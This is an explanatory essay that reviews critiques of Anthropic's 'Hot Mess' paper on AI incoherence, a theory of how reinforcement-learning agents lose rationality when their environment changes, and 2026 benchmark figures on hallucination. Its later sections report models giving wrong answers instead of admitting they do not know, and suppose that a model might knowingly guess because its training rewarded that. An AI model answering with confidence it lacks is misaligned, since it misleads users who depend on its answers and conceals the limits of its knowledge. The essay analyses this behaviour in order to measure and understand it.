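The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A critic of the paper imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9 per cent of its error is variance, but the error is so small that the model could pursue a goal very effectively. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would put us in a much better position. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems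 better than thought experiments do.

That is a reasonable defence of measuring something simple, but it doesn't answer the critic, because a share doesn't show how large the total is. The same point also answers a commenter on the post, who finds it absurd that models could become less coherent while developers celebrate that they stay on task for longer. This can happen if bias and variance both fall but bias falls faster.

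Two other critiques question what the experiments can show. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models, so they don't support conclusions about those models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the trend but argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

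### When the world changes after training

A system may also have learned to decide well in one place and then have to work in another. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a theory of this for agents that learn from rewards. They call an action perfectly rational if no other has a higher true value in the environment where the agent is used. The loss from any other action is

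loss = Q(best action) − Q(action taken)

where Q is the total future reward the agent would get by taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Adding up the losses over an episode gives the agent's "rational value risk", and the gap between this risk in training and in use is the paper's main subject.

Qian and colleagues trace the gap to two sources. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the two environments, and is at most

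L × H × D₀ + H² × L × (M + 1) × D

H is the number of steps in an episode, D₀ measures how different the starting situations are, and D measures how differently the environments respond to actions. L and M limit how sharply values and situations can change. The second term grows with the square of H, so doubling the length of an episode can quadruple the harm from the same value of D.

The intrinsic part of the gap comes from learning from a limited number of episodes. One term in its upper limit halves when the agent trains on four times as many episodes. Two other terms, for how far the agent's behaviour has moved during training and how flexible its value estimates are, don't necessarily shrink with more training. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the gap will close, even if the world doesn't change.

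Qian and colleagues tested the theory on two simple computer games, Taxi and Cliff Walking. The game sometimes replaced the agent's move with a random one during training, but not afterwards. The gap grew with more frequent replacements. A penalty on large network weights, which makes the value estimates less flexible, reduced the gap from about 35 to 15 in Taxi and from 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking. A penalty ten times weaker made almost no difference in Cliff Walking. The results are noisy because each version was run only five times.

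Cliff Walking also shows that this definition of rationality ignores what the agent has experienced. An agent whose steps sometimes go in a random direction has good reason to keep away from the edge. Once the random steps stop, it can safely take the shortest path, along the edge, so a detour counts as irrational even if it was the best response to everything the agent had experienced. Qian and colleagues choose this objective standard deliberately. They argue that training is too opaque for a standard based on the agent's beliefs, and that the agent's behaviour is what affects other people.

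They do include a second measure for cases where nobody knows the true values. It replaces Q with the agent's own estimates. Suppose an agent rates left at 5 and right at 4, when their true values are 2 and 6. If it goes left, it loses nothing by its own estimates but 4 in reality, because it is following bad estimates, as most of the contractors seemed to. If it goes right, it loses 1 by its own estimates but nothing in reality, because it has departed from its estimates and happens to be lucky. Reporting both measures would separate mistakes in an agent's estimates from failures to act on them, at least in games simple enough for researchers to calculate the true values.

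### Famous proofs and bad guesses

All of these experiments used either simple agents or models that are now outdated. The newest models reason far better in some subjects. In 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs for famous mathematical problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

They are much less reliable at recognising what they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in tests of factual accuracy. But when it couldn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 92 per cent for that model's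 predecessor. The company revised the questions in October, so these earlier figures aren't strictly comparable with the latest one.

The 59 per cent is a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The benchmark's overall score rises by one point for a right answer, falls by one for a wrong answer and doesn't change for a refusal. The coding contracts have the same payoffs, so the same cut-off of 0.5 applies.

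Suppose a perfectly calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, faces 100 questions. It knows 70 answers for certain, gives itself a 0.6 chance on each of another 20, and a 0.1 chance on each of the last 10. It answers the first 90, getting 82 right and 8 wrong, and declines the rest. Its score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 74. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is 8/18, or 44 per cent, although it has made no mistake of judgement. If it had answered only the 70 it was certain of, its hallucination rate would have been zero, but its score would have fallen to 70.

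The published figures for Fable 5.2 show a similar effect. It has the best overall score of any model, 67, and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12 per cent wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 per cent, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. The small model LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8 per cent, so a model doesn't need to know much to avoid guessing.

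A high rate therefore doesn't show whether a model's rule or its reasoning is at fault. GPT-6.2 Astra may wrongly believe that its guesses are probably right. Or it may know that they are probably wrong and guess anyway, which would be sensible if its training had rewarded right answers and penalised wrong answers no more than refusals. To find out, researchers would have to ask the model for a probability with every answer, as Barkan and colleagues did.

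Checking accounts for part of the contrast with mathematics. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and a program checks every step, 5,000 attempts give it a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one correct proof. The program identifies the failures, so the model doesn't have to. Someone who asks the model for a date or a dosage usually gets one attempt and no checker, so the model's ability to judge its own answer matters much more.

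Understanding a request is another separate skill. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to see what the user wanted. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but misreading the request could spoil a task even if the model did everything else well. A model might get a job's mathematics right 99 per cent of the time, its programming right 95 per cent of the time, and its reading of the request right half the time. If the mistakes are independent, the whole job would succeed about 47 per cent of the time.

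A theory that treats reasoning as one ability can't describe an agent that reasons well on some subjects and badly on others. A logically omniscient agent reasons perfectly on every subject. Ortega and Braun's model allows for mistakes, but uses a single number, β, for how easily the agent can process information. No single value of β would describe a model that can prove a theorem but can't tell whether it remembers a date. One could give the agent a different β for each subject, but would then have to measure each one, and the theory wouldn't predict how the model would do on an untested subject.

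Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality works better because it evaluates a whole program by its average results on the tasks it is likely to face. The best program for a limited machine could well be excellent at proofs and unreliable with dates, if its designers gave proofs more weight. Predicting where it will reason badly then depends on knowing what they rewarded, and developers publish little about that.
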